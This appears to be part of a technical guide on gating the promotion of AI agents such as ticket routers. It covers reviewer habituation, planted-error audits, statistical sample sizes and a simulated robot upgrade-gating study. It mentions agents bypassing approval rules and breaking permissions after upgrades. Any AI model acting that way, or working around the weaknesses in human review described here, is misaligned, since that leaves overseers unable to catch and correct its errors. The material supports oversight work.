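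People could plausibly catch only 40% of errors when the errors look right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that these checks missed, and participants left the defect in place on 43 of 71 such tasks. On 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This was a laboratory study, and only seven participants were advanced programmers. Those seven resolved 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners.

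Evidence also comes from ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the earliest and latest tenths, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

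An agent with those figures would be close to promotion under a correction-rate gate, and it might deserve to be promoted. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that reviewers commented less because the code had improved. They lean towards habituation, which seems plausible, but an operator who sees only corrections couldn't tell which explanation was right.

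The same problem affects approval steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic's tests provide stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, a blog that describes them second-hand, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for fewer manual approvals, so it had an interest in this result.

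GitLab, which makes software for developers, recommends giving an agent more autonomy once people accept its output often enough. GitLab also warns that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none. Both points are reasonable, but they conflict, because the acceptance rate is highest when nobody checks the output.

### Checking the people who check

An operator can keep people's judgements independent by having them decide before they see the system's choice, as clinicians do in a silent trial. This takes more work than a quick review, because a person has to do the whole task, but an operator in a later tier could limit it to a small random sample.

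A person who decides first and then sees the system's choice is biased toward their own answer. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues studied, when the AI was right and people had first reached a different answer, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. So a correction from a reviewer with a firm prior opinion is weak evidence that the system made a mistake.

A second person can help to settle disagreements. Berger and colleagues simulated this using the judgements of people who had not seen the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and against it in 47% where it was wrong, which works out to being right about 62% of the time. Always believing the first person would have been right only about 38% of the time, but relying on the second still gives the wrong verdict in more than a third of disagreements. Berger and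 colleagues suggest giving the second role to the strongest performers, who are needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

If the second reviewer sees only disagreements, however, nobody will find the mistakes that the router and the dispatcher share, such as the seven in the example above. The operator should mix in some tickets on which the two agreed, without telling the reviewer which is which.

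People don't always agree on the right answer, so the choice of judge can change a result substantially. The system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested sent 30 actions to review that two annotators considered acceptable. The developers' labels had also called for review in those 30 cases. The system had apparently matched all the developers' labels, so its score fell from 100% to 80% when the annotators' labels replaced them. The two annotators agreed with each other on every scenario, which is unusual. In the coding study, two researchers who sorted participants' messages into categories agreed on 75% of them. Before setting a target for agreement with a router, an operator should find out how often two dispatchers agree.

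An operator can plant errors to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends occasionally showing reviewers a materially wrong proposal, with the software blocking the action if they approve it. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also helps the operator interpret the correction rate. If a reviewer catches 40% of planted errors and corrects 8% of outputs, the agent's real error rate is probably nearer 20%.

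This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and they often aren't. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on a model's answers to database questions. The checks held back between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. If a human reviewer similarly caught 80% of planted errors but 40% of real ones, the calculation above would put the agent's error rate at 10% when it was 20%. A poor result on planted errors is therefore stronger evidence of inattention than a good result is of careful review. Reusing the router's own past mistakes would make the test more realistic.

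Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert for a while. Participants in the coding study resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer's alertness just after a test is a poor guide to their alertness during the rest of the week. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how reviewers handle unusual cases in real work. They also want safeguards to stop employers from using the results to punish staff.

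Outcomes, such as which team finally fixed the fault, arrive late and have the flaws described earlier. But they don't depend on reviewers' attention, so they can reveal mistakes that every reviewer missed. They are especially important if the system learns from corrections, as the Digital Apprentice does within hours. Suppose a supervisor wrongly changes a double-charge ticket from payments engineering to billing. The agent starts sending such tickets to billing, and the supervisor stops correcting it. The correction rate falls, which moves the agent closer to promotion even though it has learned the supervisor's mistake. Where outcomes arrive within a few days, it would be safer to wait for them before teaching the agent anything.

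### Reviewer load and waiting time

Reviewers also miss errors because they have too much to review, and according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore treat review capacity as part of the control system. They recommend measuring reviewers' workload, how long cases wait, how many acceptable cases go to review unnecessarily, and which reasons for review recur.

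Suppose a help desk receives 2,000 tickets a day and its router sends 20% of them to people. If a proper check takes two minutes, those 400 tickets take over 13 hours. A reviewer with seven hours can check 210 properly and leave 190 for the next day, when another 400 arrive, or check all 400 in about a minute each. Shorter checks would probably lower the correction rate and make the router look better.

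This complicates choosing a confidence threshold, because a higher threshold sends more tickets to people, who may then check each one less carefully.

The operator needs to record waiting time and reviewing time separately. In the GitHub study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments, so the extra hours were probably spent in a queue. Hsu and colleagues include approval time among their signs of meaningful review, but it should be measured from when the reviewer opens the case. Reviewing time can be informative. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the difference was time spent fixing the code.

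*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. This reduces the load on reviewers and saves their attention for decisions where it is useful, but it leaves the operator with no verdicts on routine work. A system that is confidently wrong about routine tickets would then have a correction rate near zero on them, so reviewers still need to see a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unchecked.

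## How many observations a gate needs

Reviewers' time is limited, so an operator will want to promote a system after checking as few cases as possible, but a few successes are weak evidence that a system is reliable. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* (published in Japanese as *意思決定に耐えるエージェント型AIパイロットの設計法*) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in all 20 test runs. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be almost 14%.

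### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails at rate $q$, and the result of one run doesn't affect the next. The chance of 20 successes in a row is $(1-q)^{20}$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

If the agent failed more often than that, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come out clean. The same calculation gives the number of clean cases an operator needs to rule out other failure rates:

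| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the failure rate to be ruled out gives roughly the number of cases needed, provided none of them fails. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 cases with no failures, or 473 with one.

They also assume that reviewers notice every failure. If a reviewer catches only 40% of errors, 299 clean verdicts rule out an error rate of 2.5%, not 1%.

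According to GitLab, a system that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. An operator who needs to know whether the rate is above 85% learns very little from those runs.

### Thresholds and hard conditions

GitLab separates thresholds from hard conditions, which it calls hard gates. Thresholds apply to things an agent can do better or worse, such as completing tasks, and they should rise with the risk. If an agent only explains errors to a developer, the developer can ignore a bad explanation. An agent that merges or deploys code needs to be much more reliable.

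Hard conditions cover the limits of the agent's authority. The agent must not reach tools outside its scope or get around a required approval, and people must be able to trace its actions, undo the important ones and switch it off. In GitLab's view, an agent that fixes a security hole by bypassing an approval rule hasn't completed its task. Mondaq's *Contracting For Effective Agentic AI Pilots* recommends that contracts similarly distinguish problems that allow repair and retesting from events that pause or end the pilot.

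Zero violations is a sensible hard requirement for promotion, but meeting it doesn't show that violations never happen. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs has a 40% chance of completing 90 runs without breaking it.

GitLab illustrates its approach with invented figures. An agent diagnoses failures in a pipeline, the automated process that builds and tests software, and prepares fixes for developers to approve. The team collects 30 past failures of three kinds and runs the agent three times on each, for 90 runs in total. The last column below adds the 95% confidence interval for each acceptance rate, treating the runs as independent.

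| Kind of failure | Fixes accepted | Threshold | GitLab's result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration errors | 27 of 30 | 85% | Pass | 74–97% |
| Flaky tests, which fail unpredictably | 22 of 30 | 70% | Pass | 56–86% |
| Permission problems | 15 of 30 | 85% | Fail | 33–67% |

The median human effort per failure falls from 40 minutes to 29, which meets the target of a 25% reduction. The agent commits no violations, and it refuses or escalates all ten negative tests, in which the team gives it something it must not do. The team then lets the agent prepare fixes for the first two kinds of failure. For permission problems it may only make recommendations, and it may not apply anything itself.

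This is a good way to turn results into a decision, but the two passes are weaker than they look. An agent whose fixes for configuration errors deserve acceptance only 75% of the time could plausibly have got 27 out of 30. The example doesn't follow GitLab's own advice, which is to plan enough runs for any threshold that matters or admit that the pilot can't support the claim. A mistaken pass would do little harm here, because a developer still reviews every fix.

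GitLab also cites the 90 runs without a violation as evidence that the true violation rate is below about 3%. The exact limit is 3.3% if the runs are independent, but they come from only 30 failures, each run three times. If the agent always behaved the same way on every run of a failure, the team would have only 30 independent observations, and the limit would be 9.5%.

### AgentAssay's three outcomes

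A gate that can only pass or fail has to treat 27 out of 30 as one or the other. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adds a third outcome for results that don't settle the matter. AgentAssay is software for checking whether an agent still works after someone changes its instructions, tools or underlying model. It runs the agent $n$ times on a test scenario and calculates the share of passes, $\hat p$. It then calculates a Wilson interval, a standard range for the true pass rate:

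$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(n\hat p + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{n\hat p\,(1-\hat p) + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}\right)$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. The scenario passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive otherwise. The gate combines the scenarios as follows:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Every scenario passes, and test coverage reaches a set minimum |
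| Block | At least one scenario fails |
| Manual review | No scenario fails, but at least one is inconclusive or coverage is too low |

Coverage here means how much of the agent's possible behaviour the tests have exercised. Bhardwaj measures it by combining five shares, including the share of the agent's tools that the tests used and the share of intended models they tried. He multiplies them and takes the fifth root, so coverage is zero if any share is zero. For a ticket router, an operator could measure coverage as the share of ticket types with enough judged cases.

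In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 trials and about 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 trials it just exceeds 85% and the scenario passes, though one more failure would have left the result inconclusive.

With a fixed number of trials, this rule limits the chance of passing an agent below the threshold to about 5%. When AgentAssay compares a new version with an old one, it reports a failure only if the drop is statistically significant and large enough to matter. If it finds no such drop, the new version passes only if the test was large enough that it probably would have found one. Without this requirement, the easiest way to pass would be to run very few trials.

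Under the interval rule, the agent in GitLab's example would fail on permission problems, and its results on the other two kinds of work would be inconclusive. The rule would also block the agent entirely, whereas GitLab's team can still use the agent for the kinds of work where it does well.

### How a weak agent gets promoted

Suppose a help desk's gate requires the router to be right on 92% of its last 50 tickets, which means at least 46. A router that is truly right 88% of the time will average 44. But its results will vary by luck, and the chance of 46 or more is

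$$\sum_{k=46}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.88^{k}\,0.12^{50-k} \approx 0.27$$

So this router has a 27% chance of a false promotion, a promotion it doesn't deserve. The gate also rejects some routers that deserve to pass. Checking 200 tickets with the same 92% mark reduces both mistakes:

| Router's true accuracy | Chance of passing on 50 tickets | Chance of passing on 200 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 27% | 5% |
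| 92% | 63% | 57% |
| 95% | 90% | 98% |

If the gate's threshold is 92%, a router whose true accuracy is exactly 92% has about an even chance of passing, however many tickets the operator checks. Before collecting data, the operator therefore needs to choose an accuracy that is good enough to promote and a lower one that the gate should almost always reject. The closer together they are, the more verdicts it takes to distinguish them.

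These figures are valid only if the verdicts are independent. If one payment outage produces 30 of the 50 tickets, the router may get all 30 right or all 30 wrong.

### Checking after every verdict

The 27% applies to a single check. An operator with a dashboard will often recalculate accuracy over a rolling window of the most recent 50 verdicts each time a new one arrives. If the operator promotes the system the first time the window shows 92%, the system has many chances to pass by luck.

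The first 200 verdicts contain four non-overlapping windows of 50. An 88% router has a 73% chance of missing the promotion threshold in each window, and a $0.73^4$, or about 29%, chance of missing it in all four. The chance of a false promotion is therefore at least 71%, and it is higher because the operator also checks the overlapping windows in between.

Statisticians call this peeking. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a scientist recalculates a result after every few subjects and stops when it looks significant. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measures the harm in 1,000 simulated surveys where the tested effect did not exist. The researchers checked each survey after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The conventional test produced false positives far more often than the intended 5% of the time, while a test designed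 for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%.

Checking less often helps only if the operator also raises the pass mark. With four checkpoints, each on 50 new tickets with a pass mark of 46, the 88% router still has a 71% chance of passing at least once. Raising the mark to 49 reduces this to about 5%, but a 95% router would then have only a 73% chance of passing at least once. A single check on all 200 tickets has about the same risk of false promotion, but the 95% router passes 98% of the time because the check pools all the evidence.

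A rolling window also discards older evidence. A router that was right on 440 of its first 500 tickets might get 46 of the last 50 right. A 50-ticket window would then show 92% accuracy, while the much larger full record shows about 88%. Rolling windows are better for demotion, where the operator wants to notice recent changes. For promotion, it is safer to count every verdict since the current version of the router began running.

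Other methods let an operator check the results at any time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) presents a way to adjust the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. The experimenter can stop whenever the result looks convincing without raising the risk of a false positive above the chosen limit.

On a Bayesian view, continuous checking is less harmful than this suggests. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) found that it increases the number of false positives but not the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are false. If an operator promotes routers whenever the probability that they are good enough reaches 95%, about 95% of the promoted routers should be good enough, however often the operator checks. But the operator has to start with a realistic estimate of how many candidate routers are good, which few help desks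 have, and has to use all the data. If a router reached the threshold on Tuesday and has since fallen below it, promoting it on Tuesday's figures would be a mistake under either approach.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

AgentAssay can use a sequential test, which decides after every trial whether to pass the agent, fail it or continue. The method comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. It compares how well two assumptions explain the results so far. In Bhardwaj's example, one is that the agent is right 90% of the time and the other is that it is right 80% of the time:

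$$\Lambda_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{P(\text{result } i \mid \text{accuracy } 80\%)}{P(\text{result } i \mid \text{accuracy } 90\%)}$$

The score starts at zero. Each success lowers it by 0.118, which is $\log(0.9/0.8)$, and each failure raises it by 0.693, which is $\log(0.2/0.1)$. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and each failure cancels about six successes.

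The two limits come from the error rates the operator is willing to accept:

$$\text{pass at } \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{fail at } \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$, set at 5%, is the chance of failing an agent that is right 90% of the time, and $\beta$, set at 10%, is the chance of passing one that is right 80% of the time, which for a promotion gate is a false promotion.

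Bhardwaj says a fixed-size test would need 109 trials. He puts the sequential test's average at 52 trials for the 90% agent and 34 for the 80% agent, but his formula gives about 54 for both, which is still about half as many as the fixed-size test needs.

The guarantee doesn't cover agents between the two accuracies. With these settings, an agent that is right 88% of the time would pass roughly 84% of the time, so the help desk needs different settings. It could test 95% accuracy against 88%, with a 5% chance of false promotion and a 10% chance of rejecting a good agent. An agent would then pass after 38 correct choices in a row, and each mistake would cancel 11 or 12 correct choices. The test would take about 82 verdicts on average for a 95% agent and 53 for an 88% agent. Some tests would run much longer, so the operator should set a maximum length and treat any test still undecided at that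 point as inconclusive.

Bhardwaj's experiments provide more evidence about cost than about reliability. He ran 7,605 trials for $227, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4 on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. In a comparison using four of these models, the fixed test took 100 trials and the sequential test stopped after 22. The sequential test reduced the average cost of a check by 78%, from $0.287 to $0.064.

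But the agents passed every trial, so neither test had a drop in accuracy to find. The 22 trials show how quickly the method approves an agent that never fails, not how often it would approve one that had become worse. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

He also tried comparing 14 features of each run, such as which tools the agent used and how much the run cost. This detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time according to his main results, although he gives 79% elsewhere. Such a change is a good reason to look at an agent again, but it isn't necessarily an error, since a router can produce longer explanations and still choose the right team.

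Bhardwaj's cheapest method costs nothing because it analyses recorded runs. It can check those runs for broken rules, but he acknowledges that testing a new version for a drop in performance requires new runs, because that version has no recorded ones.

AgentAssay runs an agent many times on the same scenario, which measures how consistently the agent handles it. But a promotion gate for a router needs verdicts on many different real tickets.

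### Minimum numbers for each kind of work

Suppose 2% of a help desk's tickets concern stolen accounts. The router sends 95% of other tickets to the right place, but only 30% of the stolen-account tickets. Out of 1,000 tickets, it routes 931 of the 980 ordinary tickets and 6 of the 20 stolen-account tickets correctly, for an overall accuracy of 93.7%. It would pass a gate that requires 92% accuracy, even though it misroutes 14 of the 20 tickets where a mistake matters most. A random sample of 50 tickets has a 36% chance of containing no stolen-account tickets.

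GitLab's hypothetical pilot has the same problem. Developers accepted 64 of the agent's 90 fixes, or 71%, so the agent would have passed a single threshold of 70% even though developers rejected half of its fixes to permission problems.

A gate needs a minimum number of cases for each kind of work that could cause a different kind of harm, as with LiteLLM's tiers. The operator should sort these cases by a reviewer's label or the final outcome, not by the router's choices.

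Companies often set a minimum period instead. GitLab's *Rollout plan AI builder Beta release* sets two conditions for moving a feature that writes pipeline configuration files from experiment to beta. The feature has to go at least two weeks without causing a serious incident, and at least 95% of its files have to be valid and runnable. Two weeks of heavy use would be much better evidence than two weeks in which only a few people tried the feature.

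The difference is large for rare tickets. If one ticket in 500 is a legal complaint, a desk with 200 tickets a day will see about six complaints in two weeks. Even if the router handles all six correctly, its failure rate could be as high as 39%. A desk with 2,000 tickets a day will see about 56, and if the router handles all of them correctly, its failure rate could be as high as about 5%. A minimum period can't replace a minimum count, but it is still useful as a second condition, so that the sample includes weekends or the end of a billing month.

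Testing each kind of ticket separately also makes it more likely that a router will be promoted by luck. If the operator tests ten kinds and allows a 5% chance of false promotion for each, a router that deserves promotion on none of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. Lowering the limit to 0.5% for each kind keeps the total chance below 5%, but each kind then needs more verdicts.

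### Errors too rare to count

Some errors are too harmful to allow even once in 10,000 cases. Ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 cases without an error. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299, but even that may be impractical. A desk that receives five legal complaints a week would need more than a year to collect that many, and by then the router, the teams and the products would probably have changed.

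The simplest response is to narrow the router's scope, so that it handles password resets and delivery questions while people continue to route legal complaints. The operator then doesn't have to prove that the router is safe on complaints, but only if something else recognises them. If the router decides which tickets are complaints, the operator still needs to know how often it misses one. A fixed rule that has a person route any ticket mentioning a lawyer would catch some of the complaints the router misses, but not those worded in unexpected ways.

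GitLab recommends keeping agents out of the final step where predictable behaviour is essential. An agent can write a deployment script for people to review, and the ordinary pipeline can then run it. An agent can also decide that a release needs undoing and leave a tested script to undo it. The agent can still make the wrong decision, even though the script will run the same way each time.

Planted cases supply observations faster. An operator could write 300 legal complaints and test the router on them in an afternoon. A clean result would rule out a 1% failure rate on complaints like those, but real customers may write in ways the operator didn't think of. GitLab's ten negative tests are too few to prove much by themselves, since an agent that passed all ten could still fail such tests up to 26% of the time. The tests are more useful for checking a fixed control, such as whether the software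 blocks a forbidden tool, because the same block should apply every time.

Making actions reversible limits the damage from each error. Someone who notices a misrouted ticket can move it to the right team, but that doesn't undo the hour a thief spent using a stolen card in the meantime. Until enough real cases exist, the operator should keep a person in charge of tickets like the stolen-card report, or state what failure rate the evidence leaves possible and who has agreed to accept it.

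## An experiment on gated upgrades for robot agents

Most published gates have no comparison group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the gate. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm with immediate skill updates, with updates only after each new version had passed a gate, and with no updates. The gate prevented every unsafe activation, but it also prevented most of the improvement in task success that immediate updates brought.

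The robot is an embodied agent, an AI system that controls a physical body, though here the body is simulated. A fixed planner decides what to do and calls on three capabilities: grasping an object, aligning it with a slot or marker, and placing it. Each capability is a separately installed module that comes with a description of its inputs and outputs, its permissions, its usual behavior, and how the system can recover if the module fails.

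The gate controls upgrades, so it compares new software with old software rather than with people. A help desk faces the same decision whenever it updates a router that already assigns tickets.

### What a new version has to pass

The system first registers a new version without activating it, then runs four compatibility checks. The last column applies them to a ticket router.

| Check | Question for the robot | Example of a failure in a ticket router |
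|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the planner still call the module and use its output? | The router returns team names that the ticketing system doesn't recognise |
| Policy | Do the existing rules cover everything the module can do? | The router now asks for permission to issue refunds |
| Behaviour | Does the module succeed, retry and cause warnings about as often as before? | The router sends many tickets back and forth between two teams |
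| Recovery | Can the system stop the module safely and restore the old one? | The new version has renamed every ticket category, so the old one no longer works |

The last two checks can catch problems in versions that perform better on the task. Qin and colleagues describe a grasping module that succeeds more often because it grips 40% harder and skips an alignment step. Every grasp stays within the force limit, so checking actions one at a time reveals no problem. But warnings become more frequent, and the procedure for restoring the old module relied on the skipped step.

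The new version then runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on ordinary tasks and on tasks with added noise, delays or missing tools. Next, the old and new versions receive the same live inputs in an observe-only run, but only the old one controls the robot. If the new version is then activated, the system keeps monitoring it and can restore the old version.

During the observe-only run, the system measures shadow divergence, the difference between what the two versions produce from the same input:

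$$\Delta_{\text{shadow}}(t) = d\left(y_t^{\text{old}},\, y_t^{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here $y_t^{\text{old}}$ and $y_t^{\text{new}}$ are the two outputs at time $t$, and $d$ measures the distance between them. Qin and colleagues leave the choice of $d$ open. For a ticket router, $d$ could be 0 if both versions choose the same team and 1 if they don't. If they differ on 12 of 100 tickets, the average divergence is 0.12, which is one minus the agreement rate.

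Low divergence has the same weakness as agreement with a dispatcher, because an upgrade that corrects the old router's mistakes has to route those tickets differently. Divergence is therefore more useful for choosing which tickets to examine than for deciding which version is better.

### Four verdicts

The results lead to one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Activate | All four checks are acceptable and shadow divergence is below its limit |
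| Activate with conditions | Recovery is fragile, or the setting calls for extra caution |
| Send to review | The new version needs permissions that a person has to approve |
| Reject | The interface or policy check fails |

The conditions might be tighter limits on what the module can do, or monitoring that restores the old version as soon as a problem appears. Review is used here to decide a question of authority, whereas AgentAssay uses manual review for inconclusive test results.

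A version that fails the behaviour check normally goes back to the sandbox or stays in observe-only mode, because its developers can still learn from it. A version with no working recovery path also goes back to the sandbox, or to a reviewer. If the recovery path is fragile, one description of the procedure allows activation with close monitoring, while the pseudocode keeps the version in observe-only mode. An operator copying the design would have to choose between the two, and staying in observe-only mode is safer if nobody has tested the recovery path.

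The verdict can also depend on where the robot works. Qin and colleagues set separate limits for simulation, for a real robot, and for a robot that shares its workspace with people. In a shared workspace, riskier upgrades need a person's approval.

### Safety and task success

The main comparison used 15 runs with different random seeds, which varied conditions such as the objects' positions. Each run had six upgrade rounds, and each round produced a new version of one capability. (The description of the method instead gives five seeds and eight rounds.) These are the averages for the final round:

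| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Gated upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Tasks that broke a rule or nearly did | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An activation is unsafe if the new version then behaves unsafely. The difference between immediate and gated upgrades would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003).

The reported spread around the 60% is what you would get if the final upgrade was unsafe in nine runs and safe in the other six. Qin and colleagues deliberately built faults into 24 of the 42 candidate versions, or 57%, so activating everything would be expected to produce unsafe upgrades more than half the time. If only one upgrade in 20 were faulty, immediate activation would be far less dangerous and the gate would have less harm to prevent.

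The observed rate of zero is also uncertain. Fifteen runs of six rounds allow at most 90 activations, and the gate probably made far fewer because many versions were faulty. If it made 40, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

Task success was 5.5 percentage points lower with the gate than with immediate upgrades. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.6, and Qin and colleagues estimate that they would need 25 to 30 runs to measure a difference of this size reliably. They reasonably treat the loss as real but modest.

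The paper's figures don't support its claim that the gate preserves most of the benefit of upgrading. Immediate upgrades raised task success by 7.4 points over no upgrades, while gated upgrades raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. Some of the larger gain may have come from unsafe versions that nobody would want to keep. But not upgrading was as safe as gating, and 1.9 points is small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment shows that gating is much safer than activating every upgrade, but it provides little evidence that gated upgrades are better than none.

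The gate might also be blocking good versions. In the first screening test, it accepted all 18 versions without planted faults. But in the test of the three work settings, a measure labelled "false accept rate" rose from 54% to 64% as the limits became stricter. These figures can't fit the measure's stated definition, the share of faulty versions activated, because the gate caught every faulty version in that test. Qin and colleagues discuss the measure as a rate of rejection. If it is the share of good versions rejected, the gate blocks most improvements. If it is the share of all versions rejected, it is close to what a perfect gate would produce, since more than half of the versions were faulty.

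*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, found a larger drop in task success. It compared four planners in simulated homes. One planner checked permissions, detected upgrades and logged its actions. In 25 scenarios, an upgrade arrived mid-task. The planner with these controls broke no permissions afterwards but completed only 20 of the tasks, while the other three completed all 25 and sometimes broke the new permissions. Over all 125 scenarios, the planner with controls succeeded on 69.6%, compared with 89.6% for a planner that considered only task success.

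A cautious planner was bound to give up some of the tasks, because about a fifth of the benchmark's scenarios were dilemmas in which no action satisfied every rule. The benchmark tests how a planner responds to an upgrade, but not whether a gate should have let the upgrade through.

### What the observe-only run added

The compatibility screening caught 18 of the 24 faulty versions. The other six had milder faults, and Qin and colleagues say that later stages caught them. The screening result depends heavily on the thresholds. Lowering all of them by 10% cut the share caught from 75% to 37.5%, while raising them by 10% caught every faulty version.

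The observe-only stage found problems that the sandbox had missed. The sandbox detected an average of 24 cases of behaviour drifting towards a rule violation, 18 timeouts and 6 cases of weaker recovery per run. The observe-only stage added 17 cases of drift towards a violation and 8 cases of unstable retrying, a problem the sandbox had not detected at all. Together with some additional timeouts, these made up 40% of all detections.

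One faulty version can cause many detections, so the 40% figure is not the share of faulty versions that would have got through without the observe-only stage. Qin and colleagues estimate that removing the stage would have lowered the share of faulty versions caught from 75% to 66.7%, a difference of two versions out of 24. Unsafe activations would have risen from 0% to 6.2%, while task success would have barely changed. By the same method, removing the sandbox would have raised unsafe activations to 12.5%, and removing monitoring after activation would have raised them to 10.4%.

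These estimates are rough because Qin and colleagues calculated them from the full system's records instead of rerunning the experiment without each stage. They say that partial reruns without the observe-only stage or the monitoring came within two points of the estimates, but they list independent reruns of both as future work. One of the calculated rows gives a rollback success rate of 41.7% for a system with no rollback, which is another reason not to rely on small differences between rows.

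The value of an observe-only run also depends on how much the sandbox leaves out. The unstable retries appeared only with live timing, so a sandbox with more realistic timing might have caught them. The researchers built both environments in this experiment. The silent trial of the hydronephrosis model is better evidence for observe-only testing, because nobody planted the file-format fault and its researchers didn't know to look for it.

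### Rolling back

Qin and colleagues tested rollback separately by activating upgrades and then disturbing the robot's working conditions. They added noise to its sensors, moved objects into unfamiliar positions, delayed its movements, or did all of these together. Over five runs of 48 attempts each, rollback restored a safe, working state 191 times out of 240 (79.6%). The rate was between 78% and 82% for each of the four kinds of disturbance.

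About one rollback in five failed, even though a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. A real robot arm might be holding something fragile when the new version fails, and reloading the old software wouldn't put the object down. An operator who accepts weaker evidence for promotion because the change is reversible should first test whether rollback works.

A ticket router is easier to roll back, since the operator can usually load the previous version. But the tickets that the new version misrouted stay in the wrong queues until someone moves them. A rollback test should therefore include finding and rerouting those tickets, as well as switching versions.

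The design also allows a version to be demoted less drastically, by returning it to the sandbox or observe-only mode or by limiting it to less risky settings. A help desk could similarly return stolen-account tickets to the dispatcher while the router keeps assigning password resets.

### Does the result apply to ticket and model routers?

Because the researchers planted the faults, they knew which versions the gate should reject. They also made the test easier by designing most of the faults to trigger particular checks. In one sample run, the good versions scored at least 0.997 on a combined compatibility score with a maximum of 1, while the faulty ones scored no more than 0.963. Real upgrades would often fall between these two groups, helping on some tasks and hurting on others.

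The 42 versions also covered only 14 kinds of change, which the researchers applied to each of the three capabilities. The compatibility scores were identical across capabilities, so the 24 faulty versions amount to eight different faults. None of the eight failed the recovery check in the sample run, so the screening results provide little evidence about whether that check works.

Qin and colleagues did not test on a real robot. They say the whole evaluation ran in PyBullet, a physics simulator in which each version takes two to five seconds to test. But their table of running times is for a simulated environment that they distinguish from PyBullet, where a full run of all three conditions takes 89 milliseconds, so some of the results may not have come from PyBullet.

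Immediate upgrading is a weak baseline for judging the gate, because few operators would activate every new version without testing. A simple gate that only tests task success in a sandbox would be a more useful comparison. If it prevented nearly as many unsafe activations as the full gate, the other stages might not be worth adding.

The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a ticket or model router. The types of check are more likely to carry over, because new router versions can also have incompatible outputs or excessive permissions, or be impossible to roll back. But a router's most common failure is probably a plausible but wrong choice. The simulator could score every task immediately, while a help desk often doesn't learn which choice was right until days later.

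A help desk can also give a new router only some of the tickets at first, so that any fault the earlier stages missed affects fewer of them. This isn't possible with the robot. Two versions can't control the same arm at once, so the new version goes from controlling nothing to controlling the whole arm.

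## A worked gate for an agent that assigns work

Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples now has three specialist agents, for billing, deliveries and customer accounts, plus people who handle everything else. Dispatchers choose where each request goes. The shop wants a router built on a language model to take over that job, and designs a promotion gate first. The shop's numbers in this section are invented.

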